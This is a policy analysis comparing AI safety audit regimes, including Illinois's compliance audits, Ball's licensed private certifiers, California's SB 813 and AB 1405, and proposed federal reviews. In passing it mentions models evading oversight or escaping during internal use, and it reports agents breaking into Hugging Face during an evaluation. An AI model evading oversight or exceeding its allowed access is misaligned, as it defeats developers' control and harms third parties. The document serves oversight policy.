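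### The audit from start to finish

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had brought in such specialists could presumably qualify, as could a smaller organisation that works only on AI.

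The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may attach conditions to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. The statute doesn't mention staff interviews or direct access to the models, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that the general wording covers it or negotiate for it.

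The statute limits the audit to Section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the act. Section 10 requires developers to have a framework and comply with it, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries about internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The incident-reporting deadlines and employee protections are in other sections, so an auditor need not check whether the developer reported every incident within 72 hours. But the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor must check whether the company followed that procedure.

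The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor must explain them, give the company's reasons, and include any recommendations for improvement. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whom the company has put in charge of compliance and how much authority they have. This could reveal a weakness before it leads to a violation. An auditor who looked only for violations could miss, for example, that a company had complied for a year only because one conscientious manager insisted on it.

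The rest of the report lets readers judge the audit itself. It lists the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor handled them, the methods, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

The report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The statute sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see the first reports until well after January 2028. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

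Redactions could limit what officials learn. The developer decides what to remove from the report in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to obtain the full text sometimes.

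"Trust but verify" assigns the checking to public bodies, and Schuett and colleagues want regulators to oversee developers alongside third parties. Illinois has given most of the checking to a private auditor. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties when a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, but may have to rely on the redacted report alone.

A future federal law would not necessarily end the audits. SB 315 lets developers comply through a federal standard that the state agency has approved as a substitute. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires the federal standard to mandate independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

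### Which company risks the audit reaches

Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are a useful test of SB 315 because a compliance audit can find only failures to do what the framework or the law requires. The act deals best with internal deployment. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the business. The auditor can check whether staff followed both procedures.

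A developer whose framework mentioned a safety committee would also find it hard to abolish the committee quietly. The developer would have to publish the amended framework with a justification within 30 days, and the auditor would look at who had taken over the committee's work. If the framework had never mentioned the committee, the developer could disband it without publishing anything, although the auditor might still notice weaker internal controls.

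The act is weaker on stolen secrets and sabotage. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, but none of the ten required subjects mentions training methods. A company could leave the security of its algorithms out of its framework, and an auditor would have no commitment to check. The required subjects also cover an insider altering the weights more clearly than one sabotaging safety systems.

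The act partly covers combinations of models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software, as long as the frontier model contributed materially. The developer in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example would therefore have to consider what its powerful agent could do with the weaker model's biological knowledge. However, the required framework applies only to frontier models. If a large developer ran hundreds of small models together, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not have to mention them in the framework.

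Legislators will have regular chances to reconsider these limits. Starting January 1, 2029, the state agency must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed and on other developments in frontier safety, and it can recommend changes to the act.

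## The case for licensed private certifiers

Illinois lets each developer choose its own auditor, who checks the developer mainly against a safety framework that the developer wrote. Supporters of licensed private certifiers would change both arrangements by having the government license the certifiers and having the certifiers set or apply the standard.

Ramakrishnan's co-author, Dean Ball, gives the most detailed version of the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). California nearly enacted something similar but removed most of it from the bill before the governor signed it in September 2026.

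### How Ball's framework would work

A legislature would first create a licensing commission. In a federal version, some seats would go to officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress and the president would appoint other members from outside government. The commission would license private certifiers that had technical and legal credibility and could show they were independent of the AI industry. It could also investigate certifiers and the companies they certified, but Ball would not give it broad power to write rules.

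Each certifier would then publish its own technical standards for safety and security. Ball wants few restrictions on how certifiers do this, partly because he expects AI to transform the work, for example by generating new tests automatically. He wants several certifiers, some of which might specialise in open-weight models or in startups that build products on other companies' models.

Joining would be voluntary. A developer that joined would choose a certifier, show that it met the certifier's standards, and undergo an audit every year. In return, it would get a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. A tort is a wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which the victim can sue for damages. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal but could not sue the developer for failing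 to prevent the fraud.

A developer would lose the safe harbour by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. The safe harbour would not cover claims under statutes such as civil rights or consumer protection laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. For example, a certified developer would generally be protected if a user got help from its model with a biological weapon, but not if the model escaped while the company was using it internally.

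A developer that stopped meeting the standards could lose its certificate. The commission would also audit certifiers periodically and could revoke the licence of one that had been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer certified by that certifier would then lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, but he designed it to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient certifier. If one developer caused a disaster, others that had chosen the same lax certifier would be exposed to lawsuits too.

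### Regulatory markets and Fathom

Much of the idea comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that governments license several private regulators in each field, which would compete for clients on cost and efficiency. Companies could switch regulators but would have to have one. Ball would make joining voluntary, so his certifiers would also have to compete with the existing legal system, in which developers without a certificate face ordinary lawsuits. He sees this as a test of which system works better. But a developer that doesn't expect to be sued could stay out, however dangerous its models are.

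Ball argues for private bodies because he has several doubts about government. Congress often underfunds agencies even when both parties support their work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip export controls with outdated computer systems. Agencies are also usually slow to adopt new technology. Developers may hesitate to share sensitive information with an official who could use it against them. A central AI regulator would also give every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers and doctors, a single place to lobby for rules protecting its own work.

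Ball allows that some of these reasons to expect difficulty are uncertain. He notes that the American and British AI safety institutes hired able experts despite government pay and hiring rules. A private certifier would not depend on Congress for its budget, but it would still need money, and the companies it certified would be an obvious source.

When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of private governance, though he states that the views are his own. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, the California bill that tried to put the idea into law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, Fathom believed that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. Fathom therefore stood to gain from the bill. Its estimate is also a problem for the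 theory, because a market with so few certifiers and frontier developers may not have much competition.

### What the safe harbour gives up

The safe harbour is the main reason for a developer to join and the most disputed part of the proposal. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $8 million a year and prevent $10 million a year in expected harm from users' misuse. A developer that had to pay for that harm would save $2 million a year by taking the precaution. With a safe harbour, it would have no financial reason to spend the $8 million unless its certifier required the precaution or customers cared about it. The certifier's standard therefore has to replace the incentive that the threat of lawsuits would have provided.

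The Senate committee's analysis argues that developers with immunity would do the minimum needed for certification and have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. No certifier can foresee every risk of a system that people use in unpredictable ways. Negligence law can deal with some of the risks a standard leaves out, because a court can judge after the event whether the company took reasonable care.

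Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse of a technology with so many uses. Judges and juries without expertise in AI would set the first standards, in whichever cases reached them. Victims have a reason to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller one was more at fault. Ball also cites estimates that only about half of the compensation in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. The law already protects telephone and electricity companies from liability when customers use their services to commit crimes.

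Ball's comparison with telephones and electricity also helps his opponents. He acknowledges that many such industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas AI developers could decline his form of regulation. He can answer that developers that declined would remain liable, so every developer would face pressure from either certification or liability. That answer is convincing only if certification is demanding. The developers with the most to gain from protection against liability are those that expect the most claims, and a certifier has to be willing to turn them away.

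Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A $2 billion judgment would matter to a company worth hundreds of billions, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The safe harbour therefore gives up less deterrence against the worst catastrophes than against serious harms that a company could pay for.

Ball would accept a narrower safe harbour, which might apply in full only to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or the developer could have no protection. Someone would have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit began, and Ball suggests naming a neutral third party to do it. He also considers using the presumption for all claims, though he expects that some developers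 would then choose not to join.

### Whether competition would make certifiers better or more lenient

Supporters expect competition to keep certifiers efficient, because a certifier that demanded pointless paperwork would lose clients. A government regulator can keep making its rules more complicated, since developers have no alternative to it. Competing certifiers could also try different methods, which is useful when nobody yet knows the best way to assess a frontier developer.

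A certifier that demanded expensive but necessary precautions could lose clients for the same reason. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers could compete for business by lowering their standards. Financial auditors face a similar conflict, since the companies they audit also pay them. Ball proposes making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry jobs off certifiers' boards, and limiting the share of staff who come from the industry. Those measures would weaken personal ties to developers, but a certifier with no other income would still depend on developers' fees.

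Ball's main safeguard is the threat to revoke a certifier's licence, which would be hardest to carry out against a certifier that covers much of the industry. If one body had certified three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, even if the failure involved only one of them. The commission would face heavy pressure to issue only a warning. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, would be more credible, but Ball's outline relies on revocation.

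### SB 813 from its first draft to the governor's signature

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which documents every version. By March 26, 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney had replaced that text with a proposal for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which the attorney general would designate for three years at a time. These organizations would certify AI models and applications of all kinds, including those from developers far from the frontier.

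This draft offered much broader protection than Ball's framework. It made certification an affirmative defence, so a defendant could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that the system was certified when the harm occurred. The only exception was intentional misconduct, so the defence would have protected even reckless defendants. According to the Senate committee, it would also have covered businesses that used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

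Consumer lawyers and advocacy groups opposed the bill, as did trade associations whose members stood to gain the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already cite its compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care, so the bill did not need to take away victims' rights. A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because they thought traditional agencies would struggle to keep up with the technology.

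McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0. A victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In an ordinary negligence case the victim already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so the presumption would probably have given developers little extra protection. Another amendment specified that certificates would apply to models and applications, not companies. Ball had argued for regulating companies instead.

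By January 2026, the bill no longer included the liability protection. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version that would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. In that version, the certifiers had become independent verification organizations (IVOs). A later draft gave the commission seven members, including people from AI companies, universities and civil society. The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the law's requirements. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standards.

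*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, records the Chamber's objection that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee suggested giving the commission more staff or using working groups. Legislators later removed the commission and both sets of standards, but kept the working groups.

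| Version of SB 813 | Who chooses the certifiers or IVOs | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification defeats a claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | Certification creates a presumption of due care, which victims can rebut |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None |
| July 2026, with committee amendments | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit under a published standard is relevant but not conclusive |
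| Signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |

### What SB 813 does

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs and how it will suspend or remove them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must also report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

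The agency will therefore judge whether an auditor is competent, but the act does not require it to decide how safe an AI system has to be. The act doesn't provide for safety certificates either. It omits most of Ball's bargain, since a developer can hire a state-approved assessor but gets no safe harbour for doing so.

Under SB 813, nobody has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. Failure to meet a standard under the act can't by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

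This wording does not stop the lawsuit, create a presumption in the developer's favour or change who has to prove what. The legal summary on Mondaq calls its exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause also covers unfavourable audits, so a victim could presumably point to one that found problems the developer never fixed. The audit need not be done by an IVO, but it must be done under a standard "identified" through the act, and without the commission it is harder to know which standards those will be. If the Consumer Attorneys were right that courts could already consider such evidence, the clause may change very little.

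*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls California's law the first of its kind in the country. That claim is doubtful, because Virginia's governor approved a bill on independent verification organizations in April, and it took effect on July 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). California's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

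### Compulsory registration and the executive order

AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, regulates auditors whether or not they want IVO status. Starting January 1, 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework would probably count, but a test that examined only the model, such as whether it could help make a biological weapon, might not.

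An earlier draft, available on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, covered only audits required by state statute. The Assembly committee noted in July 2026 that California had not yet enacted any such requirement for AI systems, so there might have been nothing to register for under that definition. The final definition includes audits that companies commission voluntarily.

According to Mondaq, the law's conflict-of-interest rules bar an auditor from taking a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and from evaluating its own earlier work. The auditor also can't assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Under that rule, a developer's former head of security would have to wait a year after leaving before auditing its security.

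Audit reports must describe the audit's results and limits, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and remedies for any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general. The law treats certified public accountants in good standing as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements, and their own state board coordinates enforcement.

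AB 1405 doesn't require any developer to be audited either, but it may make a future requirement easier to pass. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes trade groups that had called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", with no settled standards for audits or auditors. The committee concluded that this gap was the main obstacle to requiring audits, rather than a lack of interest in them. The bill's registration of auditors will fill part of the gap by setting rules for them, but it won't define a safe developer.

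On September 18, nine days after signing both laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The order moved the deadline for the IVO application rules and criteria from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027. It also set an earlier date for opening the auditor registry, but Mondaq gives the new date as May 1, 2027 in one passage and December 1, 2027 in another. Auditors still don't have to register until 2029.

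The order also directed the agency to work with national experts on recommendations for stronger rules, due by November 16, 2026. They are to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. They are also to consider whether to station IVO staff inside frontier companies and have IVOs verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. If California made that verification compulsory, it would have an audit requirement like Illinois's, but with state-approved auditors.

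## The cases for government review and for voluntary checks

Illinois's auditors and California's independent verification organizations are private bodies. Some critics want public officials to do the checking instead, usually with the power to stop a release. Others want outside checks to be voluntary, because compulsory ones could cost too much or protect the industry's leading companies from competition.

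### What a licence adds to an audit

An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company first applies to test the drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. It then runs clinical trials, usually in three phases, and submits the results in a second application. FDA staff review the evidence and can refuse approval until the company supplies more. Nuclear reactors also need a licence before they can operate.

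A licence therefore lets officials block a model before the public faces the risk, which an auditor cannot do. It also requires the company to show that its model is safe, whereas an auditor has to find a fault. Under the Illinois act, a developer could release a dangerous model in February 2028 and learn from its auditor a year later that staff had skipped a promised safety test. The state could then seek a penalty, but people would already have been using the model for a year. Requiring every developer to get approval also reduces the pressure to rush, because each company knows that its rivals must wait too.

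### Gottheimer's bill

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models. The federal government already has a voluntary system under the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Developers may give officials access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), his office called the order a step in the right direction but complained that a purely voluntary order "lacks real teeth".

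Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

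Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The lack of capacity may be temporary, since private firms can hire more people. Clearances give the government a more lasting advantage, because judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon may require classified knowledge of how such weapons work. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl shares the California Senate committee's worry that competition for clients would make private assessors more lenient.

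Gottheimer's bill would let a developer deploy a model if the NSA doesn't finish its review in time. Drug law has a similar rule for starting human trials, but a company can't start selling a drug just because the FDA is late. The bill would apply the more lenient rule to general release, so a dangerous model could be released because the NSA lacked the staff to review it in time.

Like other rules that apply at release, the bill would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

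### Jayapal's federal charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license AI companies as well as their riskiest systems. Under her National AI Charter Act, a company would need a federal charter to operate, as a national bank does. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new National AI Charter Authority would approve those for smaller companies, and every charter would need renewal after ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

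High-risk systems would also have to undergo tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The government could revoke a company's charter for the worst conduct, a step that Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* describes as essentially a corporate death penalty.

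Much of the plan concerns economic power. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and it would have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These terms might be worth having for other reasons, but they would do little to reveal whether a model can help make a pathogen.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms before doing business. Her comparison supports approval by a regulator better than approval by Congress, because a national bank gets its charter from a Treasury bureau, not from Congress. A ten-year charter also gives little control over models that developers replace every few months, so safety would depend mostly on the testing before each release. Jayapal has not yet defined "AI company",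 so it is unclear whether, for example, a hospital that trained its own model would need a charter.

### A binding standard without a licence

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes something between a licence and an audit. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The rules would apply to any company that had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

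Government examiners would conduct a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, judging adequacy against the federal minimum. Each framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If officials and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would stop until they settled the dispute. Meeting the standard would therefore be a condition of deployment, including internal deployment, though the developer would not need a permit for each model.

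Senior officials could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release in response to unforeseen dangers that the standards did not cover. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent.

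Earlier proposals also gave this work to a public body. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

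| Proposal | Who reviews | Power over a release | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2 | Federal agencies | None under the order, because taking part is voluntary | In force |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Developer must carry out recommendations, unless the NSA misses its deadline | Before two House committees |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress, a new authority and federal testers | High-risk systems need approval | Outline only, not introduced |
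| ARI's blueprint | Federal regulator, later joined by private verifiers | Halt during disputes over safeguards; emergency orders | Advocacy group's proposal |

### Expertise, delay and political discretion

Officials who can refuse a model's release need to understand the model, but most people with the expertise to help them are employed by developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models under voluntary agreements, but industry sources told the New York Times that the administration had sidelined the center.

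ARI replies that the government could use the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. It expects that as the number of developers and models grows, officials will run short of time before competence. Private verifiers would then take over part of the compliance work, but only after the regulator had certified that enough qualified ones existed. The government would always do some of the examinations itself and would never delegate the judgement of whether a framework was adequate. The plan is reasonable if Congress funds it, but Ball's complaint that Congress underfunds agencies applies here too.

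Better staff would not solve every problem, because the tests themselves are weak. A drug trial uses patients much like those who will later take the drug, but an AI test may not resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. It is very hard to learn much from such a test beyond the setting in which it was run, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Private auditors have the same difficulty, but a wrong result does more damage when it determines whether a company may release its product.

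Gottheimer says in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that his bill "isn’t about stopping AI", and its deadlines limit the delay for any one model. But if a developer produced a substantially modified model every two months and each review took the full 60 days, it would have a model under review almost all the time. Officials would probably face pressure to define "substantially modified" narrowly, which could let risky changes escape review.

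The most serious objection to government review may be political discretion, because officials who can block a dangerous model can also block one from a company that has displeased the president. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, urged the administration to publish the framework it was using for its voluntary reviews. ARI also claims in its blueprint that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". That is an advocacy group's allegation, but the Commerce Department's June order against two of Anthropic's models shows that officials can act without a published threshold.

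The Anthropic case also weakens the objection, since the administration restricted a model without any licensing law. A statute that named the officials responsible, set criteria and let courts review decisions quickly could leave less room for favouritism than there is now. The tests could remain political even if private bodies ran them. Scholl points out that vaccines have become a political issue even though they are safe.

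### A shortage of assessors

Some critics of compulsory assessment worry less about the government's power than about delays and a shortage of assessors. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X compares the problem to a city that requires bridge inspections when only three firms are qualified to do them, getting an appointment takes nine months and nobody explains a rejection. It argues that such a shortage has the same effect as a ban.

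Suppose a law required an approved assessment before every major release, and three approved firms could each complete four a year. Five leading developers that each released two major models a year would use ten of the twelve assessments available each year. If six newer companies each needed one of the remaining two a year, the last of them would wait until the third year. A company with billions in revenue could keep an assessor on retainer and survive a delay, while a startup might run out of money.

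Verifiers are in short supply. ARI, which favours strict regulation, says no healthy market for them exists today, and trade groups told California legislators much the same. It is less clear that current proposals would shut out small companies. The Illinois audit applies only to large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would require licensed assessors only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and very high AI spending. The 12-engineer laboratory that Amuse on X worries about would have to grow enormously before either requirement applied. Illinois also doesn't require the audit before a release, so a long wait for an auditor could put a developer in breach of the law but would not keep its model off the market.

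The objection is more convincing against a system that requires approval before release, whether the assessor is public or private. It could also apply where no law requires an assessment, if large customers refuse to buy from companies without one. Amuse on X suggests publishing waiting times, giving written reasons for rejections and letting developers reuse valid evidence with another assessor. These changes would make compulsory assessment fairer without abolishing it.

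Critics also find it suspicious that leading companies support the rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports one such endorsement, and Amuse on X quotes Vice President JD Vance as uneasy that frontier companies are asking for regulation. An established company may well want rules that it can afford and its rivals can't. But it may also expect regulation anyway and prefer one national law to several state ones, so its endorsement alone is weak evidence that it plans to keep out competitors.

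### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary checks. On September 29, 2026, the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Amazon, which develops its own Nova models, did not sign.

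The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main commitments. Each company will have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company addresses the findings.

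The arrangement resembles the internal controls of a public company, and it might catch a monitoring system that had stopped working. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were operating as intended. The four commitments also don't include publishing the auditor's report or sending it to the government, both of which Illinois will require in redacted form.

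Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, thinks the accord lacks the rules that would make an outside assessment believable. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who may act as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge its own work. It could also agree to examine only a few minor risks, and customers might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

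Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm could gain business if companies had to use qualified assessors. Her criticism is still sound, because anyone can see that the commitments contain no such definitions. Her proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications and accreditation where appropriate, deserve more caution because they could favour firms like hers and worsen the shortage of assessors. She recognises part of this problem and warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers.

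### When an assessor finds a problem

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, doubts that better definitions would be enough. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The article also raises the question of whether Congress will pair audits with mandatory fixes. Under the accord, only the company, through its own board, can act on a bad report.

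In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen and two colleagues warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, which suggests that even a legal duty to audit may achieve little if its scope is wrong.

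The CDT paper also points out that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Suppose an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, and the model systematically marks down disabled people. An auditor checking the developer's precautions against bioweapons and cyberattacks would have no reason to notice. This is a good argument for additional checks on hiring, lending and policing, but a catastrophic-risk audit is still useful for its own purpose. However, a company or legislature may mistake a favourable audit for proof that a model is safe in every respect.

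Extending every audit to cover these harms would be difficult. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. The staff who can test whether a model can help with pathogens are also unlikely to be experts in employment discrimination.

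### Prospects in the new Congress

The November 2026 midterm elections made compulsory rules more likely but did not settle which kind Congress might choose. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' authority.

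Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so a member would have to reintroduce the American AI Security Act. Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join a united Democratic party.

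## Which developers each kind of trigger catches and misses

Whether the new Congress chooses government reviews or private audits, the checks will apply only to developers that meet the law's trigger. A trigger can fail by missing a dangerous developer or by imposing an expensive duty on a harmless one.

### How well training compute tracks capability

In 2024, critics of compute thresholds pointed mainly to small models that beat much larger ones. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gave the example of Aya 23 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed BLOOM, a model with 22 times as many. Hooker attributed this to better training data and methods, and concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

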